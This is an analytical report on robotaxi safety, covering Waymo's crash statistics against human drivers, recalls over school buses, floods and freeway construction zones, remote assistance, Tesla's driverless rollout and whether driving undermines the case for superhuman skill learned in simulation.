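By early October 2026, the Los Angeles Times had counted three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In January 2025, a driver in San Francisco hit the back of an empty Waymo in standstill traffic, in a crash that involved several other vehicles and killed one person. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car struck him and drove off, according to the federal report described in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. That Waymo was also empty and slowing to turn into a car park, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

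The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. A rough estimate is possible using data from Teoh and colleagues, who recorded 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened later and outside the five areas.

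A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. The evidence therefore suggests a lower death rate but falls just short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The comparison is approximate because the human figure covers different years and a different mix of roads. RAND's threshold of 275 million miles no longer applies because it assumes a fleet with no deaths.

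If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate of 2.2, Waymo would need about 560 million miles to demonstrate it, according to RAND's formula for comparing two rates. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the three months between its last two releases, so it could reach that total around the end of 2027. These calculations again assume that crashes are independent, which would not hold if the cars' shared software had a dangerous fault.

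### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and operators in China

Other operators are much harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies in their data published little or no mileage data and no national rule required them to. The researchers counted 53 incidents for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and judged ten of them reportable or possibly reportable. Without knowing how many miles Zoox's cars drove, we cannot tell whether they crash more or less often than human drivers.

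Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, is the clearest reason not to apply Waymo's results to the whole industry. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage reported to California's regulator to compare robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while Cruise had a significantly higher one. The samples were small, at about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and the crash counts included minor contacts that human drivers might not have reported.

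A crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis would need separate mileage for cars with and without an employee aboard, because an employee may prevent crashes. It would also need a benchmark covering the same operating hours, because a service that stops at 11 p.m. avoids some of the most dangerous hours for driving and is not directly comparable with one that runs all night. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla was moving the closing time of its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Musk said the company was still working on detecting pets that are hard to see at night.

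The American reporting order does not cover crashes in China, so neither Teoh and colleagues nor Jang includes the robotaxi fleets there. Comparing those fleets fairly with human drivers would require local crash reports, mileage and human crash rates for the same streets. Waymo's figures cannot be used as a substitute for local data, as Cruise's record in San Francisco shows.

Jang's method avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so an operator could have a favourable mix and still crash too often. Across all operators, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In rear-end crashes serious enough to be included, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers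 the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the figure was 14 per 100, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 45.

Selecting driverless crashes from the federal data can give misleading results because companies record the driver differently. Waymo records the driver as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator. Keeping only the reports marked "none" for 2021 to 2024 would leave 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company.

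### What "superhuman" means in driving

In chess, "superhuman" means better than the best human players. Waymo's crash rates support a more modest claim, because the comparison is with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. By that standard, the term is justified for avoiding crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags on surface streets in the five areas. It is also justified for serious injuries, though the size of the advantage is less certain because there were only three cases. The data do not yet support the claim for deaths, freeways or snow.

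The word also applies to Waymo's whole service, including its choice of streets and its remote assistance, not just to the driving software. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

A more demanding benchmark is the sober, attentive driver used in Waymo's simulated tests. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) called for this kind of standard. Teoh and colleagues consider both benchmarks legitimate, because one concerns how people actually drive and the other how well they could drive.

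To match Waymo, attentive drivers would need fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. No one knows whether they do, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The closest evidence is Waymo's own simulation of the Chandler crashes, in which Waymo's system did only slightly better than the company's model of an attentive human.

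## Failures on the road, 2018 to 2026

A crash rate gives the frequency of failures but not their causes. The best public evidence on causes comes from accident investigations and from the reports that makers must file with NHTSA when they recall vehicles for a safety defect. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means new software or tighter limits on where the cars may go. A recall covers every car that ran the faulty software, though most of them may never have shown the fault.

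### Two early cases

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an employee at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and each time the label changed it stopped using the record of where she had been. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

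The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the employee to step in. She had been looking at her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber later removed the delay and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that the repair worked for this crash, but the test was easy to pass because the engineers knew exactly which crash to prevent.

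The second case involved a Cruise robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled out of traffic, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that one camera had kept her legs in view, but the software had not identified them as a person's. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped after such a collision.

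California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits when the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators. The report omitted the most important fact, that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Outsiders often depend on the operator for the first account of a failure.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

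The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the driving system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on while a school bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. In December it recalled 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix.

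The case supports what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued, that a software change can undermine earlier evidence of safety. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles before August, but the fault did not exist yet, so those miles could not have revealed it. School buses are easy to include in a simulation, so rarity is a poor explanation for missing the fault. The filing does not describe the tests that Waymo ran before the release.

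The fix did not end the violations. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, which is consistent with NHTSA's account if the later violations took place during the winter or did not lead to citations.

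Several faults may have produced the same offence. NHTSA opened its original investigation in October 2025 over a car that had come out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and passed in front of it. A car in that position has a different view of the lights and the stop arm from one following the bus. Waymo's fix could have corrected the fault the company described and left another in place. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA intends to identify the causes of the later incidents and that the NTSB is running its own investigation.

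### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the street. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and it said they had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the outage produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer. The stopped cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. It then began giving the cars information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

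Testing one car at one dark junction would not have exposed this fault, which arose because so many cars requested help at the same time. A simulator could reproduce it only if it included the whole fleet and the people answering the requests. Independence Day fireworks also caused traffic disruption involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

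### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" on faster roads.

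The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. It called this an interim remedy and was still working on a permanent one when it filed the recall in May. The limits were apparently not enough. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month after cars entered flooded streets.

The car had detected the flood but needed a better rule for deciding whether water was safe to cross. Waymo's world model can generate floodwater, but more realistic images of water would not have corrected this mistake.

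### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Miami followed in May 2026 and Austin in September. During 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or construction zones |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car, in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five cars, in Phoenix |
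| 18 May | Seven cars, in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents |
| 9 November | Three cars |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's explanation of the first 13. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to closure information.

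In the May entries, the cars instead drove between cones into an adjacent lane where work was under way. Waymo said the driving system may have put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a fault in planning and the second a fault in perception, and the filing does not establish how many cars had each.

Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were in a Waymo in May when it drove into a construction zone with signs, lights and police ahead, "and it sped up". Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

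Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars, all capable of driving on freeways without a human, because their software might let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 17 June in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the remedy was still under development. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

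According to the filing, Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June. Popa says freeway rides resumed in late July. The dates may differ because the cars drove on freeways again before they carried the public there.

The entries resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that a widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

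Waymo made another change on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the latest recall filing, cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and rides. The DMV called the cars' freeway operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the entries had recurred despite the restriction and repairs that followed the incidents in May. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the DMV lifts the order. After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo paused freeway driving in all its other markets too. The Associated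 Press (2026) lists five markets where Waymo drove on freeways, including those in California.

Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The record fits the DMV's description better than Waymo's, because Waymo had made changes after the Phoenix entries, then again in June and on 6 November, and by 9 November new entries had followed each change.

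On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the recall covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet.

### An officer out of sight

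Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a crash on 8 May, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes most fully. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that had emerged from behind a large obstruction.

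A human driver would normally assume that an order to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. The car correctly identified the gesture but did not keep acting on it. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November.

### Which failures came from rare events?

The next table sorts the cases by how often a large fleet would meet each situation. The frequencies are rough estimates, because operators do not publish them.

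| Case | How often a large fleet meets the situation | What went wrong | Did one condition affect many cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing mid-road, Tempe | Daily | The software lost track of her path, and its braking came too late | No |
| Person under the car, San Francisco | Almost never | The software misread the collision and pulled over | No |
| Stopped school bus | Every school day | The car moved off to clear the way | Only through shared software |
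| Citywide power outage | Rarely | Too many cars asked for help at once | Yes |
| Flooded faster road | After heavy rain | The car slowed but did not stop | Yes, potentially |
| Freeway construction zone | Daily | The car missed the closure or gave it too little weight | Yes |
| Police traffic break | Occasionally | The car tried to pass | No |
| Officer briefly hidden | Occasionally | The car stopped obeying the signal | No |

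The Cruise crash is the clearest example of the long tail of rare road events. Few developers would have a recording of another car throwing a pedestrian under theirs, and a programmer could reasonably have expected pulling over to be safe after most minor collisions.

Failures involving school buses and construction zones are much harder to explain as rare events, because both are everyday sights. A defender of the rare-event explanation can point to the variety of construction-zone layouts. The Straits Times reports that Waymo attributed its latest freeway recall to "unusual circumstances". One oddly marked closure could also cause several cars to fail in a night, which would fit the cluster of seven in May.

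This reply probably explains some of the entries, but not the whole series. The cars entered closures in at least two metropolitan areas, in spring and again in autumn, and some of the closures had been planned. Koopman's heavy-tail argument concerns fleets that keep meeting new kinds of surprise. These cars kept meeting the same kind, so the main difficulty was making a repair work across different layouts.

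The road-works tests by Ghosh and colleagues, which left perception out, support this interpretation. Three planners that relied only on learning scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, while one that followed written rules scored 53 and one that combined the two scored 57.5. The researchers suggest that learned planners need training data that covers work zones better. Waymo's software differs from these planners, but the company also cited a planning fault in its explanation of the May entries.

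Several of the failures involved a sensible rule that took priority at the wrong time. Uber's car was supposed to avoid braking for false alarms, Cruise's to clear the road after a collision, and Waymo's to let buses through and keep away from freeway hazards. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". That describes the flooded road and the hidden officer well, but it fits Phoenix less well because the cars there did not recognise the signs.

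### When many cars fail together

Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but driverless cars that run the same software can share the same fault. Twelve of the 13 entries by driverless cars in April and May happened on two days. Such clusters violate the assumption of independence behind the usual formulas.

For independent failures, the typical error in a count is about the square root of the count. If failures come in groups, it is closer to the square root of the sum of the squared group sizes. The two methods give:

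independent: √13 ≈ 3.6, or 28% of the count

grouped by day: √(1² + 5² + 7²) = √75 ≈ 8.7, or 67% of the count

The grouped figure is rough, since it rests on only three days and assumes that the cars on each day failed for a common reason. But it shows that the 13 entries are weak evidence of the long-run rate, equivalent to about two or three independent failures.

Shared conditions can cause clusters of failures even when the software works as designed. When an outage left junctions dark in San Francisco, each car had a defensible reason to ask for confirmation, but together the waiting cars blocked streets. A storm can likewise flood many roads on the same afternoon. An operator that adds cars to a city therefore increases the number that one outage or storm can stop, unless it also changes how the cars respond.

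Shared software also allows a fault to be corrected across a whole fleet quickly. Waymo installed its school-bus fix in every affected car within 12 days, faster than anyone could change a habit in millions of human drivers. This helps only if the fix is right, and the later bus violations and freeway entries show how hard that can be to know.

### Counting failures without counting successes

None of these cases gives a failure rate, because nobody has published how often the cars handled the same situation well. If Waymo's cars had encountered 1,100 freeway closures between 1 October and 9 November, the 11 entries would be a failure rate of 1%. If they had encountered 110,000, the rate would be 0.01%. The DMV could reasonably act on either rate when there were workers behind the cones, but the two imply very different levels of skill.

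Comparing the cars with people also requires knowing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board considered that rate before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives no figures for it. The human rate is harder to measure, because police catch only some offenders, while a driverless car records its own violations.

Publicized cases are not a random sample either. The federal school-bus investigation began with a media report of one incident, and the video from Interstate 280 spread widely before the DMV announced its order. The public may never learn of an awkward failure that nobody filmed, and news outlets don't report on cars that wait correctly behind a bus.

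The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn entries is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the entries had been independent events, the true collision rate could still have been as high as 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. Even with a low rate of injury crashes, the cars may fail at closed lanes too often for a regulator to allow them on freeways.

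## Limits on where the cars drive, and human help

California's order kept Waymo's cars off a type of road they had handled badly. Operators also set limits themselves, by choosing the streets, hours and weather in which a driving system works. They also employ people to help the system with scenes it cannot interpret. Both measures reduce how many surprises the software has to handle alone.

### Maps, permits and road types

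Waymo maps a service area in detail before it carries passengers there. Because the software already has the fixed layout of each street, it can devote its computing power to whatever is moving or new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo says the map also gives it a head start on the checks it makes before opening a service. A map helps least where road crews have just moved the lanes, and Waymo's cars failed repeatedly in such places in 2026.

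Permits limit where driverless cars can operate. *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (CBS News, 2025) reports that on 21 November 2025 the state's DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the entire San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Until then, Waymo could operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and mainly within the city limits of Los Angeles. The company gave no timetable for most of the new territory, so a permit map doesn't reliably show where people can get a ride.

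Waymo added road types in stages. It carried the public in Phoenix for five years before it opened freeway rides there. Weather limits can change within hours, as when the company barred its cars from faster roads in areas at risk of flooding after a Waymo car drove into water in April 2026.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program driverless cars to stop when unsure and ask for remote assistance. Stopping to ask gives the software more time and a second opinion, but it is not always safe. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to pull off the freeway if a request goes unanswered, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). During the San Francisco power outage in December 2025, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according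 to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

### What the remote workers decide

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote workers. Their replies give the fullest public account of remote assistance.

A Waymo car asks for human help when a scene is ambiguous, sometimes even when its software could confidently proceed. An available worker with the right training takes the request, which might be to check whether the cabin is clean or to find a path around an obstacle. Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents'* (2026) quotes a Waymo spokesperson who described the requests as generally "multiple-choice questions". Tangermann explains in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that the worker can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras and may pick a lane or propose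 a path. Workers answer within seconds on average, then wait for a request from another car.

The software keeps control of the steering and brakes while it receives human advice, and it can delay following the advice or reject it. In one example from Waymo's letter to Markey, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

This safeguard has failed at least once. NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A car can check a suggested path for cyclists, but when it asks a person what a scene means because it is unsure, it has less basis for overruling the answer.

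Markey's office also criticises the connection delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second to centres abroad matters little when a worker takes several seconds to answer and the car is still monitoring the road.

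Some companies allow a person to move the car remotely. Waymo's American team can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but the company said it had never used this outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote workers can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla told Markey that this lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or its own field staff.

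### How many cars each worker covers

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half the workers were in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half were in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Each week, the cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

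| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the fleet per worker | 3,000 ÷ 70 | 43 |
| Cars in motion per worker, at an assumed average of 20 mph | 4,000,000 miles ÷ 168 hours ÷ 20 mph ÷ 70 | 17 |
| Most worker time available per ride | 70 × 604,800 seconds ÷ 400,000 | 106 seconds |
| Most worker time available per mile | 70 × 604,800 seconds ÷ 4,000,000 | 11 seconds |

At 20 mph a mile takes 180 seconds, so even if the workers never paused, they could attend to only about 6% of the driving. This is strong evidence that people aren't secretly driving the cars, but much weaker evidence that the cars rarely need help, since 106 seconds would be enough for ten short answers on every ride.

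How often the cars request human help is not public, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially over time and that the software resolves the "vast majority" of them before a worker answers, but it published no figures for either claim. It gave two reasons for withholding the rate, which are hard to reconcile: that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding the system's performance, and that the data would give competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress".

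Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026, after it improved its cars' ability to change lanes and go around things. This suggests that better software can eliminate most requests of one kind. But these figures are shares of the total, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

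The disclosures are selective in other ways. Waymo published its connection delays and the result of an outside audit, which confirmed that its workers give advice rather than drive. It kept its incident logs and the exact boundaries of its system confidential. Tesla disclosed the locations of its two remote centres, Austin and Palo Alto, but not how many people work there.

An average of 43 cars per worker also does not account for sudden demand. Suppose 70 workers each need 30 seconds per request. If 700 requests arrive evenly over an hour, the workers are busy about 8% of the time. If all 700 arrive at once, the last car waits five minutes. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Waymo had a backlog of this kind during the San Francisco outage and eventually told its cars to pull over and park. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars'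 software. Missy Cummings concluded that regulators should control how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

More workers might not have been enough. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult when the company handles each car's request separately.

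### Opening a new city

A company needs workers as well as a map to operate in a new city. Waymo told Markey that it creates hundreds of jobs in each city it serves, including professional drivers who validate the technology, electricians who build charging stations and crews who construct depots. It forecasts requests for remote assistance by city and time of day so that it has enough workers. Zoox gives its remote workers extra training whenever its service area grows. Some states also require permits, and in California Waymo needs approval from both the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission.

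The companies' letters give no preparation times, so it is unclear whether preparing a city takes less time than it used to. Waymo opens cities more often than it once did, including four on one day in February 2026, but a company with more money and staff can prepare more cities at once even if each takes as long as before.

The engineering work behind Waymo's San Diego launch is hard to measure from outside. Waymo received its DMV permit in November 2025, planned to welcome riders in mid-2026 and opened in early September, more than nine months after the permit. That period included waiting for the second regulator, and preparation may have begun long before the DMV permit.

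### Tesla's route to driverless service

Waymo starts driverless service in a small area and then enlarges the area. Tesla begins by selling a Level 2 system, called Full Self-Driving, that customers supervise on most kinds of road. It then removes the supervisor in selected cities for its robotaxi service.

Tesla's customers drive on road layouts and in weather that no robotaxi fleet encounters, and each time a driver takes over, Tesla may learn about a weakness. But supervised miles provide little evidence of how the system performs alone. Waymo uses the term "false summit" for the approach of improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive itself. Waymo is a competitor with its own approach to defend, but the objection follows from the difference between supervised and driverless miles.

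Tesla's driverless service was small until recently. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, described slow progress until August, when the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors. Tesla claimed more than one million unsupervised miles by 3 September, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Waymo was driving a million miles in less than two days in February. Even with no injury crashes, one million miles would be only about a quarter of the 3.9 million that RAND's formula requires to show an injury rate no worse than human drivers'.

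On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla's robotaxis ran without a safety monitor, about three months after Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). By 12 November, the service ran around the clock in five cities in Texas and three in Florida, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Tesla still used human supervisors in the San Francisco Bay Area.

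On 19 November, Tesla opened public rides in Dallas in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Dallas was the Cybercab's second city, after limited parts of Austin in September (Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026)). By then Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless use in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,321 (Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026)). In late May it had registered 42. A registered car may run without a driver but doesn't necessarily carry passengers, so these numbers are a better guide to Tesla's plans than to the size of its current service.

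The two strategies have led to similar services, in which both companies run driverless cars in selected parts of certain cities, with remote workers on call. Tesla still had to launch city by city, despite its years of supervised driving across the country.

### Ordinary engineering or an unsolved task

Service areas and remote workers can be seen as ordinary engineering. Many successful machines work only in restricted settings. Trains stay on tracks, and lifts stay in shafts and have an alarm button for calling a person. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, wants people to talk about the partnership between humans and driverless cars as something normal. Interiano compares Aurora's remote workers to the dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said there was "no fundamental reason" for the Cybercab to be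 limited to Austin, and that Tesla started there because it wanted to fill that city with Cybercabs first (Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026)).

Senator Edward J. Markey sees the same arrangements as a sign that the cars are less capable than their makers claim. In a statement, he urged companies to be honest about their "reliance on human help" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy even if nobody steers the cars remotely. Tangermann likewise concludes that the cars still depend substantially on human intellect.

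The comparison with lifts has limits, because a lift has its shaft to itself, while Waymo's cars share the streets in their service area with cyclists, drunk drivers and children. Their low crash rate there is therefore evidence of skill in open traffic. But rare events also happen inside the service area, which is why the cars need human help even on streets that Waymo has already mapped.

Markey's argument is also incomplete, because he does not know how often people help. Companies still use remote workers, but that does not prove the software needs them as much as it once did. One worker for every 43 cars costs far less than a driver in each, so an operator has little reason to remove the last workers even if the software could nearly manage without them. Tesla's restricted areas may be where its software is good enough, or only where the company has gathered enough evidence and the law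 allows it to operate.

Comparing how often Waymo's cars request help in different cities would help to show whether their driving skill is general or depends on years of local adjustment. If it is general, they should request help about as often in a newly opened city as in Phoenix. Otherwise, they should request it much more often at first. Waymo records these requests by city but does not publish them.

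## Whether driving is a counterexample to superhuman performance through simulation

Robotaxis often come up in arguments about AI in general, because after more than a decade of work they still depend on chosen streets and human help. The argument that they are a counterexample has four steps:

1. If practice in simulation were enough to produce superhuman skill at real tasks, it would have produced a superhuman driver early, because driving is an ordinary skill that most adults have.
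2. Developers had billions of simulated miles in which to practise.
3. Driverless cars arrived years later than many forecasts and still cannot drive everywhere.
4. Practice in simulation is therefore not enough.

The first step assumes that tasks that are ordinary for people are easy for machines. Christiano, who lost his bets on robotaxis, doubts this. Humans evolved to perceive the world and react to it quickly, so driving may be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. A learner driver needs under 100 hours of practice, but has already spent many years seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do.

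The second step treats simulated miles as practice, but many of them were used to test existing software, as in Waymo's Carcraft. GigaFlow did use self-play for training, but its results appeared only in 2025. Companies may have tried something similar earlier without publishing it. Based on the public record, though, the delays before 2025 are weak evidence of what large-scale self-play can do.

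### Three claims that driving might refute

"Not enough" could also mean several things, and the evidence on each is different.

| Claim | What would count against it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone can produce a superhuman driver for real roads | A serious attempt that fails on the road | None of the published self-play planners is known to have driven on a public road |
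| Simulation and road data together can do so in a limited domain | Crash rates no better than those of human drivers | Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers |
| Either method can do so on any road and in any weather | Many years of well-funded failure | No car can do this yet |

The claim about simulation alone has been neither proven nor refuted. The Tartu planners performed poorly even when moved from one simulator to another, which is a reason to doubt it. A failed road test would be much better evidence against it, but nobody has published one.

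Driving supports the claim that simulation can lead to superhuman performance in limited domains, if "superhuman" is taken in the modest sense that fits Waymo's crash record, though how much simulation contributed to that record is unknown. The domain also has to be narrow, because Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the company added freeways.

No car has yet borne out the claim about open settings. Musk and anyone else who said such a car would exist by now were wrong. This does not show that the car is impossible, but each further year of failure makes it more likely that there is an unknown obstacle.

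### Drone racing

Drone racing is a closer physical test of training in simulation. Human pilots wear video headsets and steer small four-rotor drones through gates at more than 100 km/h. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions using only its onboard sensors and computer.

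Swift's control network learned by trial and error in a simulator. At each moment it received

reward = progress + view + smoothness − crash

The network earned points for progress, measured as the reduction in distance to the next gate, and for keeping that gate in the camera's view and flying smoothly. It lost 5 points and the run ended if it hit a gate or left the permitted space. Training took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

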